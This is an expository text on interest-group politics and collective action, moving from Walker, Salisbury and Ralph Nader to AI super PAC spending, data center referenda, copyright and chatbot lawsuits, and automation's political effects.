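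Walker's survey gave little support to Olson's main explanation for large lobbies, selective incentives, which are benefits available only to members. Only about 15 percent of citizen groups offered their members insurance, and on average they got about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and personal services. The best-known exceptions were the American Association of Retired Persons and its sister group for teachers. Their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, which Walker attributed to medical insurance, tours and discounts.

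The survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980. It missed citizen groups that had failed despite having a patron, so it can't show how much a patron improves a new group's chances. Walker also counted any financial help, however small. But he asked every kind of group the same question, so the loose definition doesn't explain why citizen groups were so much more likely to report receiving it.

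### What organizers get in exchange

If outsiders supply the money, a movement can grow without its beneficiaries becoming any angrier. The sociologists McCarthy and Zald made this point part of resource mobilization theory in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). They had already described what they called professional movement organizations, which have full-time leaders, raise much of their money from sympathizers who don't suffer the harm, and claim to speak for a large group of people who have joined only on paper or not at all. McCarthy and Zald even thought leaders could sometimes create a grievance by persuading people they had one.

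This account fits a consumer lobby better than a mass movement. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, assessed the theory against the movements of the 1960s and 1970s and argued that a group's existing organization matters most. Civil rights campaigners, for instance, could recruit through black churches and colleges that had existed for decades.

The political scientist Robert Salisbury asked in 1969 why anybody would take on the job of organizing. In his exchange theory, an organizer, like a small business owner, invests capital to create benefits and sells them to members for dues. The benefits may be material, such as insurance, or they may be good company or the satisfaction of standing up for a cause. If 10,000 members pay $30 each and their benefits cost $20 per member, the organizer has $100,000 left for a salary or for lobbying on whatever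 the organizer cares about.

An organizer doesn't have to be selfless, and can succeed even if most of the public free rides, as long as enough people pay to join. But this gives the organizer a reason to choose harms that attract paying members. Salisbury thought that groups offering only the satisfaction of supporting a cause would be cheap to start but would fold quickly, because members can easily stop paying when their enthusiasm fades. An organizer with a patron is less vulnerable to this, but has to keep the patron satisfied.

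### Ralph Nader and car safety

Wilson's entrepreneurial politics depends on people like Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars shows what the job involves.

Nader found his issue as a law student in the late 1950s, when he began writing about car design. Crashes killed nearly 40,000 Americans a year at the time, and most people still blamed the drivers.

Next, Nader needed evidence that would stand up to an industry with far more engineers. He used technical papers, patents, court records and information from insiders. Doctors and engineers had already spent years studying how people die in crashes, so his contribution was mostly to gather the evidence and use it to accuse the industry. *Unsafe at Any Speed* opens with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose owners were already suing General Motors over its handling.

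The press took a greater interest after General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life. In March 1966, the company's president apologized to him at a televised Senate hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

Nader had been advising a Senate subcommittee on car safety since before his book came out, and he worked with congressional staff and reporters as a safety bill took shape. Both chambers of Congress passed it in 1966 without a dissenting vote. The law let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects.

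Enforcement took much longer. Officials proposed a rule in 1969 that would have led to airbags, but the industry and successive administrations delayed it, and the Reagan administration revoked a later version in 1981. The insurance company State Farm challenged the revocation, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government in 1983. Airbags became mandatory in all new cars only with the 1998 models. Nader could keep up the pressure because he had built organizations to do it. He sued General Motors for invading his privacy, spent the $425,000 settlement on more consumer campaigns, and founded the advocacy group Public Citizen in 1971. His former colleague Joan Claybrook ran the car safety agency in the late 1970s and then led Public Citizen for more than 25 years.

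Nader spent years on the issue before the law passed. He had little money, and strangers questioned his friends about his private life. The need for a villain may have led him to criticize the Corvair unfairly. In 1972, the government reported that the early models were no more likely to go out of control than similar cars of the time. Buyers also paid more for cars with the new equipment. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which canceled out the benefit, but later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. The government estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960.

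It's hard to say how much of this was due to Nader. The Senate hearings began before he published the book, and General Motors gave him more publicity than any campaign could have bought when it had him followed. Other people probably had good evidence about other harms but were forgotten because no company drew attention to them in this way.

### Did foundations tame the civil rights movement?

Nader got much of his early money from an opponent, who couldn't tell him how to spend it, but a group that relies on foundations may have to please them. In 1986, Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined whether this happened to the American civil rights movement. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, explains that they combined newspaper reports of protests with funding records to study whether professional organizations and outside money started the movement, and whether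 elite funding co-opted or steered it.

The answer to the first question was no, because black protest came first and outside funding peaked later. That counts against any theory that organized resistance requires patrons. The people who boycotted Montgomery's buses in 1955 paid for much of the boycott through church collections. They suffered a heavy loss every day and already had somewhere to meet, so they avoided most of the problems that Walker's citizen groups faced.

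On the second question, Jenkins and Eckert concluded that foundations mostly reacted to protest by supporting moderate and professional organizations. This support steered the movement towards lawsuits and lobbying, and may have hastened the end of mass protest. But the professionals also helped put new legal rights into practice, and they did not abandon the movement's goals. Research described in the same slides suggests that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates, possibly including organizations that disapproved of the radicals.

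Moderate groups can come to dominate a movement without any group changing its position. If foundations fund only groups that were already moderate, those groups grow and the others shrink. To show that funding made a particular group more moderate, we would need to show that its demands or tactics softened after the money arrived, and rule out other reasons for the change.

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that a left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, drew the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People away from its campaign against racial violence and towards education in the 1920s and 1930s. The legal historian John Fabian Witt replied that the association's leaders had their own reasons for the change and used the fund for their own purposes. Both accounts hold that the fund had an agenda, but they disagree about whether the fund or the association's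 leaders directed the change.

Patrons can also misjudge the effects of the work they fund. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration encouraged foundations to pay for voter registration in the South, partly because it hoped this would be less confrontational than sit-ins. Young activists took the money and went to register voters in Mississippi, where white officials and their supporters responded with arrests, beatings and murder.

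### Groups that have no members

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that for more than a century, millions of Americans belonged to federations such as the Grange and the American Legion, which had local chapters, regular meetings and elected officers. Many of these federations recruited people of different classes. From the 1960s, groups run by professional staff took over much of their political role. These groups raise money by mail and from foundations, and ask supporters for little more than a check. Skocpol worried that because their leaders don't need to hold meetings, ordinary people lose a place to learn how politics works, and the well educated set the agenda.

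According to The American Prospect (1992), at most a dozen very large pressure groups dominated Washington in the 1950s, when unions represented about a third of workers outside farming. A 1991 directory of the city's most prominent organizations listed 328 interest groups, 98 think tanks, and 682 corporate offices.

Critics have answered that the old federations were less democratic than they look in hindsight. Many excluded black people or women, and some of the new groups exist to defend the people the federations excluded. Walker's evidence suggests another reply, that many citizen groups had no members to lose and probably would not have existed without patrons and staff. In the study of 98 lobbying issues, having more members barely improved a side's chances of success.

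In 2013, Skocpol applied her argument to climate change, a diffuse harm. She blamed environmental groups for the failure of a 2010 climate bill because they had bargained with companies in Washington without building a network in the states that could pressure senators. Others blamed the recession, the 60 votes needed in the Senate, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. One failed bill can't show which explanation is right, but staff and members do seem to be good at different things. A small staff can follow a rule on airbags for thirty years, which few volunteers would do, while only a large membership could have produced the volume of letters that protected Social Security in 1981.

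### Who pays in the politics of AI

Advocacy about AI risks fits Walker's pattern closely. For years, its main patrons were a few people who had made fortunes in technology. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of the foundation Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Both were early investors in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

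The sums grew much larger before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of the candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million. The donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

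The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving another $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, for a total of $40 million. Public First Action had already reported raising $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't see who gave most of the rest.

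| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported funding | $125 million | $80 million by June, plus $20 million from Anthropic in July |
| Money passed to its campaign committees, from filings to early November | $40 million | $24.3 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it had just over $20 million left after the election. Together, these amounts come to only about $72 million, so some of the $125 million may have been pledges.

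AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. This was about 2 percent of the roughly $4 billion of outside money that PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) lists for congressional primaries and general elections. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $170 million, more than twice as much as the AI groups.

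The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on AI safety, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. Estimates of what the two sides spent on the race range from $21.3 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) to $27 million (Fortune 2026), probably because the sources counted different groups. Bores lost, although his side outspent its opponents by roughly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would take no cues from either side's companies.

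Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the networks feared the public's hostility to AI. The networks may also have preferred to back likely winners who would remember the favor, as White describes crypto groups doing. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so its overall win rate is weak evidence of its power.

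Voters may not have known that the AI industry was involved, since none of the ads Koltai describes mentioned AI. One of Leading the Future's committees praised a Democrat in Utah for opposing Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas for belonging to it. The committees Public First funded also changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience. Even if such ads had won more races, their success would not have shown what voters wanted done about AI.

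### A lawsuit on behalf of everyone

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's computer systems, and they warn of a permanent loss of human control.

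A court order would be a collective good because it would protect even people who have never heard of Public Citizen, and four organizations are enough to request the order.

But the plaintiffs can't sue on behalf of humanity, because California's law requires a private plaintiff to have lost its own money or property. The four groups therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The injury that may get the case into court is thus some staff time at four nonprofits, although the danger the suit alleges is that everyone alive could lose control over AI.

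No one elected these groups, and people who want new AI models sooner have no way to dismiss them. This matters less in a lawsuit than in an election, because the judge has to decide whether the companies broke the law, whatever the public wants. It would matter more if the groups negotiated a settlement, since they could give up demands that other people care about. A defeat could also make later suits harder for everyone else.

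### Does money from AI companies help?

Company money can help a diffuse interest to be heard. Without it, Public First would have been a much smaller opponent for Leading the Future. A cause can also be good when its backers have a financial motive. State Farm stood to save money if fewer people died in crashes, and its lawsuit helped to give everyone airbags.

Some of Anthropic's published policy aims would burden the company itself. It wants governments to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and have the power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Other aims would protect it from competitors. It supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on people who copy American models by training on their output. Stigler would add that large companies can afford testing and auditing more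 easily than new ones. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

This kind of accusation can hurt a campaign even if it is false. If diffuse interests win partly because they seem legitimate, as Trumbull argues, a safety group may lose some of that advantage by taking a company's money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's donations with those of OpenAI's president and the investors, more than $180 million in all, rather than treating Anthropic as the public's champion. It argues that this money drowns out ordinary people.

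Anthropic says that its $40 million cannot be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* calls this a severe limit. The limit may be weaker than that, because money is interchangeable. If a group has $60 million from other donors and wants to spend $25 million on campaigns, it can spend Anthropic's money on education and the other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action's reported figures are close to this example, although some of its other donors may have set conditions too.

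Former employees can be more independent than companies, and they know things that outsiders don't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a group that forecasts AI progress, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. But former employees who donate while still holding company shares have a conflict of interest. A donor with $10 million in shares would lose $5 million if a strict law halved their value. Donors can reduce this conflict by selling the shares or giving them away before the policy fight begins.

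As with the civil rights groups, the best evidence that money has tamed a group would be a change in its demands after the money arrives. A recently founded group has no earlier record to compare, so we have to look at demands that would hurt its patron. A group funded by Anthropic can fairly easily ask for rules on testing and transparency, because the company openly supports them. Asking for a halt to the development of new models would be much harder. Public Citizen, which accepts no corporate money, could ask a court to impose a halt on Anthropic, but Public First Action would find that difficult while the company supplies as much as two-fifths of its reported funds.

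## AI harms that have already met organized opposition

Much of the campaigning about AI in general depends on patrons, but people have also fought particular AI systems that harmed them or were about to. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies 43 of these disputes. The researchers found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and adding cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. To qualify, a case needed identifiable people making specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, so manifestos and online arguments didn't count. The researchers stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them.

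They found four kinds of challengers:

- People whom a system had harmed directly usually complained or sued, for instance over a misleading chatbot or a cut in their home care.
- Public-interest groups supported these people, or acted for large populations whose harms were hard to pin on anyone.
- Unions, professional associations and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred, as Google's staff did over a contract with the Israeli government.
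- Regulators joined in when gaps in the law or national borders limited what they could do alone.

Some opponents objected to a single decision, and others to a system's design, its use in areas such as policing, the institution behind it, or data centers.

The institutions often replied that somebody else was responsible. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that only employers make hiring decisions, but a court rejected that argument. Air Canada described its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Others withheld evidence. Idaho called the formula it used to set Medicaid budgets a trade secret. Arkansas gave back pay to people whose care an algorithm had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

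People tended to get a remedy when the harm was well documented and they could trace it to a particular decision. Four disputes ended within a year, including one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, someone had clearly chosen to use the system, and the institution had an easy alternative. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development met none of these conditions and achieved little.

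Tracing a harm to a responsible party didn't always lead to a remedy. Several European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying because it has no assets or office in the EU. Idaho lost in court and had to replace its formula, but still hadn't fully done so nine years after the 2017 settlement.

Like the lobbying studies, this one can't show which harms went unopposed, because Pi and colleagues chose cases where people acted. They also left out any harm where nobody could name an opponent. Their study is therefore better evidence about how traceability affects who wins than who fights.

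### What neighbors of a data center lose

AI data centers are large buildings full of computers that need electricity and, often, a lot of water for cooling. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worry about the electricity and water use, the land the buildings take up, and the noise of generators and cooling systems. In return, a town may get jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

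Some of these losses are concentrated and others are diffuse. Suppose a data center costs each of 200 nearby households $20,000 in lost sleep and lower house prices, and adds $2 to the monthly bills of a million electricity customers. The neighbors lose $4 million in total, and the customers lose $24 million every year. We would still expect the neighbors to lead the campaign, because each has far more at stake. If they succeed and the company builds in the next town on the same grid, the neighbors lose nothing, but the electricity customers still pay the extra $2 a month.

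Neighbors can also find one another and identify an opponent more easily. Rogelberg (2026), in *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*, describes how this happened in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people. The mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital, a data center developer, in July 2025. According to Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived there for nearly 20 years, residents learned about the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. Swartz worried about noise near an elementary school. He contacted other residents, formed a group called Voices of Harwood, and by January had drafted an amendment to the town's charter. Secrecy can delay such a campaign, but a company can't hide a construction site for long.

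Local campaigns also need fairly few people. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data center needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of the land, and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A proposed statewide ban on large data centers needed 413,487 signatures. Wilmington's requirement equaled 35 percent of the voters in the last election for governor, which is a large share, but signing a petition takes a minute rather than an evening, so only the organizers have to do much.

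Some petitions failed. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

### What they have won

Voters rejected new data centers in 46 of 47 local referenda in 2026, up to and including election day. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports Ballotpedia's count of 40 out of 41 on November 3 and six out of six earlier in the year. The law professor Aziz Huq, in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), mistakenly places all 47 in the November election. A consulting firm that Rogelberg cites counted 45 measures in that election, with the same single exception.

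"Rejected new data centers" is also too strong for some of these results, as this breakdown of Ballotpedia's 41 measures shows.

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused a rezoning or other step towards building | 6 |
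| Expressed opposition in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large developments (Harwood) | 1 |

The exception, a vote in Harwood, wasn't a clear victory for data centers either. Voters defeated Swartz's amendment 325 to 105, but it would not have affected the project already under construction. The amendment also covered other large developments, and the mayor said its reviews would be too expensive for a small city (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

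Local referenda on data centers have gone heavily against them, some by large margins. Nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed letting the city council approve AI data centers, according to Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. But these votes are not a random sample of American towns. A town that welcomed a data center, or disliked one without organizing, would usually not have held a vote. Ohio also held 21 of the 41 referenda, and four of those concerned land in Wilmington.

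Timing helped the opponents too. Before construction starts, they only have to keep things as they are, an advantage they share with lobbyists defending existing policy. In Monterey Park, California, the developer withdrew in March and took no part in the ballot campaign. Governing reports that the ban had no formal opposition.

Opponents have also won a temporary statewide halt in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026, that stops new large data centers for up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). It was the first statewide moratorium in the US. Maine's legislators had approved one earlier in the year, but their governor vetoed it (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

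The order is milder than the bill New York's legislature passed in June. It covers projects that use at least 50 megawatts, while the bill starts at 20 and would also require data centers to produce their own energy. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI preferred Hochul's approach. In late October, Hochul had not said whether she would sign the bill, and had until the end of the year to decide. The moratorium is a concession to opponents, but it may also have helped the industry avoid a stricter law.

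### Why unions disagree

Data centers also bring concentrated benefits, and some of the beneficiaries were organized long before the first protest. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that building unions have sided with the developers. In May, the main electricians' union urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on construction. Union members do about a third of the work on data centers, three times their share of construction as a whole. About 700 union members were already working on one site in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle.

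Office workers have more reason than electricians to oppose data centers, because AI may replace them. But an electrician knows which site and contractor offer work this year, while an office worker can't tell which data center will run the model that takes over their job, or whether any will. Blocking one data center would take months of work from the electrician and hardly change the office worker's prospects. Unions of office workers therefore have more to gain from bargaining with their own employers over how they use AI than from opposing data centers.

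Local planning disputes over AI projects are what Wilson called interest-group politics. The neighbors, the developer and the building trades all have a lot at stake, while people who might lose or gain a little from AI elsewhere have no reason to attend the planning meeting.

### Can local opposition grow?

Huq thinks the losses neighbors complain about are a small part of the problem. A few companies have borrowed heavily to build computing power, and he argues that they can repay their debts only by selling AI on an enormous scale, most likely as a cheap replacement for office workers. If they succeed, income will move from workers to the owners of capital. Because most democracies tax capital less than labor, governments will then have less money to help people who lose their jobs. If the companies fail, they will probably ask the government to rescue them, as banks did in 2008.

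By this argument, a town that bans data centers protects its water and quiet but not its residents' jobs or taxes. Huq considers federal action blocked for now, so he wants states and cities to take steps that could lead to national regulation. His prediction about jobs is disputed, but even if it is wrong, a local ban can't keep out harms that come from using AI, because they will reach the town wherever the computers are.

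Other writers are more hopeful about the existing movement. In Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026), Liza Featherstone argues that people across the political spectrum are working together, and that the left can lead them towards wider aims such as public ownership of electric power. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in late 2025, and The American Prospect's *Demands for Data Center Moratoriums Surge* (2025) linked such calls to successful local campaigns.

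New York is the best evidence for this view. Hochul ruled out a moratorium on data centers in May, imposed one in July, and then made it central to her reelection campaign. By October, at least 15 other states were considering a ban or a pause. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centers, also introduced restrictions over the summer. Local groups now have leaders, mailing lists and experience, which Olson's theory suggests large groups struggle to acquire.

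Residents who have stopped a data center have solved their own problem. If they keep campaigning, it will be for other people or because they have come to care about AI more broadly. Companies can also offer benefits to residents who are still campaigning. Hochul's administration has suggested that a data center should provide $1 million in local benefits for every megawatt it uses, so a 50-megawatt project would bring a town of 10,000 people $50 million, or $5,000 per person. That might be enough to split a local campaign, but it would do nothing for an office worker in another state.

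There is also a case against letting local opponents decide. Daily Journal's *America's AI future needs a national strategy* argues that every American stands to benefit from data centers, and that a state that opts out makes companies less likely to build them in the most suitable places. If that is right, a local ban is client politics, because it benefits the neighbors while the loss is spread across the country.

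### Do people object to the building or to AI?

Whether local groups will join a wider campaign depends partly on what they object to. Opposition to data centers has grown. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Americans who opposed one in their area rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July. A Heatmap poll found 75 percent in August, although part of that difference may come from how the two pollsters asked the question.

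Many opponents of data centers also dislike AI. Huq cites surveys in which most Americans distrust AI and two-thirds have a negative view of AI companies. But if most people dislike both AI and data centers, we can't tell whether one attitude causes the other. In a national poll after the midterms, more than half of voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the pollsters asked about the two together.

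Opposition to data centers appears to extend beyond the immediate neighbors. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and most of them can't have lived next to a proposed site. They may still have been thinking of their electricity bills or of a data center that could be built in their own town.

Commenters on a forum post, *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, disagreed about why people oppose data centers. One thought that most opponents care about local effects, so a local ban satisfies them even if the data center is built elsewhere. For someone worried about AI in general, the same ban may achieve nothing. Another replied that local effects are only one of seven concerns, and that people fight data centers because that is where they have a chance to act.

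The campaigns suggest that local losses determine where people organize. Harwood's group formed after residents heard about one project, and Wilmington's formed to overturn one rezoning. The rules that voters approved in Grove City, Ohio, apply to developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, regardless of what their computers are used for. Dislike of AI may matter more on election day, when voters can express it with no extra effort.

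A better test would be to describe the same building to two random groups of people, telling one that it will train AI models and the other that it will store hospital records. If both groups objected equally, AI would not be the reason. There will be a second test as developers offer quieter cooling, their own power plants and payments to towns, because opponents who mind only the building should become less hostile.

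People who oppose data centers in polls may not treat them as a priority. New York voters supported the moratorium by two to one in August, but in October only 2 percent of likely voters called data centers the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22 percent for the economy.

### Authors and publishers

Most authors could not tell whether AI companies had used their books. In 2023 and 2025, *The Atlantic* published search tools that let them look up their titles in collections of pirated books used to train AI. Like the blood tests for lead, the tools let people who suspected a harm confirm that it had affected them and identify its source.

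Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 on behalf of many others. The next year, the judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. News publishers and other authors have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and those cases were still pending in November 2026.

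Free riding didn't stop the suit, because in a class action the lawyers do the work for a share of the money. A firm that expects a fee of $100 million and thinks it has a one in five chance of winning can afford to spend up to $20 million, even if nearly all the authors do nothing. Copyright law also helped, because owners of registered works can usually claim at least $750 per work without proving lost sales.

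The authors won compensation for the copying, which they could trace, but not for competition from AI-written books, which may cost them more. In a similar suit against Meta, another judge thought such competition could be a strong argument, but the plaintiffs had offered hardly any evidence of it. A novelist whose sales fall by a tenth can't easily show which readers chose an AI-written book instead.

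### Families and chatbots

In 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots. Other families sued too, and Pi and colleagues report that public-interest groups coordinated several of the cases. The coordination helped present the deaths and injuries as a pattern, which is harder for a company to dismiss than a single tragedy.

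Each family had suffered so much that it had reason to sue even if nobody else did. The chat records gave the families evidence that most victims of a diffuse harm lack, though a company can still argue that a child was already ill or had other troubles. Character.AI claimed that its chatbot's output was protected speech and not a product, but the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept this at an early stage and allowed the suit to proceed.

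Character.AI restricted minors' chats while the families' individual lawsuits were still pending, after pressure from journalists and regulators. The restriction applied to every child who used the service, so the lawsuits helped produce a collective good, although we can't separate their influence from that of the regulators.

### How the three cases compare

The table sets out the five features of a harm for each group.

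| Feature | Neighbors of a data center | Authors of pirated books | Families suing over chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each loss | Moderate, and large for the closest homes | Fairly small for most | Extreme in the worst cases |
| Number of victims | Often hundreds or thousands per site | Hundreds of thousands of books | Few known so far |
| Visibility | High once the plan is public | Low until authors could search for their titles | Often low until parents read the chats |
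| Traceability | High for noise, lower for electricity prices | High for copying, low for lost sales | The company is known, but it can dispute the cause |
| Suddenness | A plan or groundbreaking gives a clear date | Copying was quick, but lost income is gradual | Harm may build for months before a crisis |

The three groups differ greatly in how much each victim lost and how many victims there were, so neither a heavy loss nor a small group seems necessary for organized resistance. All three could name a company and something it had done, and all three had a procedure that a few people could start, such as a petition, a class action or a suit for damages. Because every group had both advantages, we can't tell which mattered more.

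Comparing harms from the same source is more informative than comparing the groups, because the opponent stays the same. Neighbors have blocked data centers, but electricity customers elsewhere on the grid may still pay higher prices. Authors have received money for pirated copies of their work but not for competition from AI. If chatbots make millions of children slightly lonelier, no parent could show that their own child would otherwise have had more friends.

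## Political responses to job loss from automation

Automation often eliminates jobs in a way that keeps the victims apart, which makes it harder for them to organize, even though someone who loses a job to AI may lose most of their income. A thousand workers dismissed from one factory already know one another and can picket within days, but if 1,000 companies each dismiss one bookkeeper over two years, most of those bookkeepers will never meet.

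The 1,000 bookkeepers will also hear different explanations for losing their jobs. One employer blames a weak economy, another has merged with a competitor, and a third has moved the work to India. Even a company that bought AI software may not know whether it would otherwise have kept its bookkeeper. The bookkeepers therefore have no common opponent, even though they all know what they have lost.

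### Hiring that never happens

A company can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose 150 of its 1,000 office workers leave in a year and it replaces only 100. The 50 other people it would have hired are statistical victims, because no one can identify them. A graduate who gets no reply to 80 applications can't tell whether AI now does any of those jobs, and has no coworkers to organize with.

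Some evidence suggests that AI is affecting young workers in this way. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job postings from about 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted generative AI, they employed fewer junior workers relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, not because more left. But the researchers counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to introduce the technology, and such firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

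In August 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that job growth since late 2022 had slowed more in industries where AI could automate more of the work. The slowdown was clearest in call centers and entry-level jobs, according to the Korean news report *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but interest rates also rose sharply that year, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the slowdown.

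### Chinese imports and American elections

The best evidence on how job losses affect politics comes from trade. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and many American factories that made competing goods closed or shrank. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied how this competition affected elections in 432 congressional districts.

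A place's exposure is the growth in Chinese imports in each industry, weighted by that industry's initial share of local jobs. A town full of furniture factories was therefore far more exposed than one full of hospitals. The measure counts only the import growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export, so that changes in American demand would not distort the results. The table compares a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

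| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed district |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Donations from left-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | about +35% |
| Donations from right-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | about +23% |
| Chance of electing a Republican | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |

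The Republicans' overall share of the vote did not rise. They seem to have won more seats because they gained votes in close districts, although those estimates are imprecise. In places where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, exposure to imports instead helped liberal Democrats, whose gains came mostly from moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and the estimate for conservative Republicans is significant only at the 10 percent level.

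Part of the response concerned trade. Autor and colleagues cite earlier research in which legislators from exposed districts became more likely to support protectionist bills. But these districts also turned to candidates who differed from moderates on many issues besides trade.

Exposure to imports had little effect on which party won until 2010, when most of the growth in imports was already over. If AI follows the same pattern, job losses could continue for several years before they affect elections. The response may also be weaker because the losses would be more spread out. Autor and colleagues think people could easily recognize the damage from imports because it hit particular industries and places. Bookkeepers work in nearly every city, so automating their jobs would not hurt any one city as much as imports hurt towns that made furniture.

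### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots are a closer comparison to AI. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply use each person's current occupation, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now stacks shelves would look safe from robots. They therefore estimated which jobs a similar person would probably have had before robots spread. In outline, their measure is

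exposure = (p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + …) × R

where each p is the probability of working in an occupation, each a is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is the pace of robot adoption in the country.

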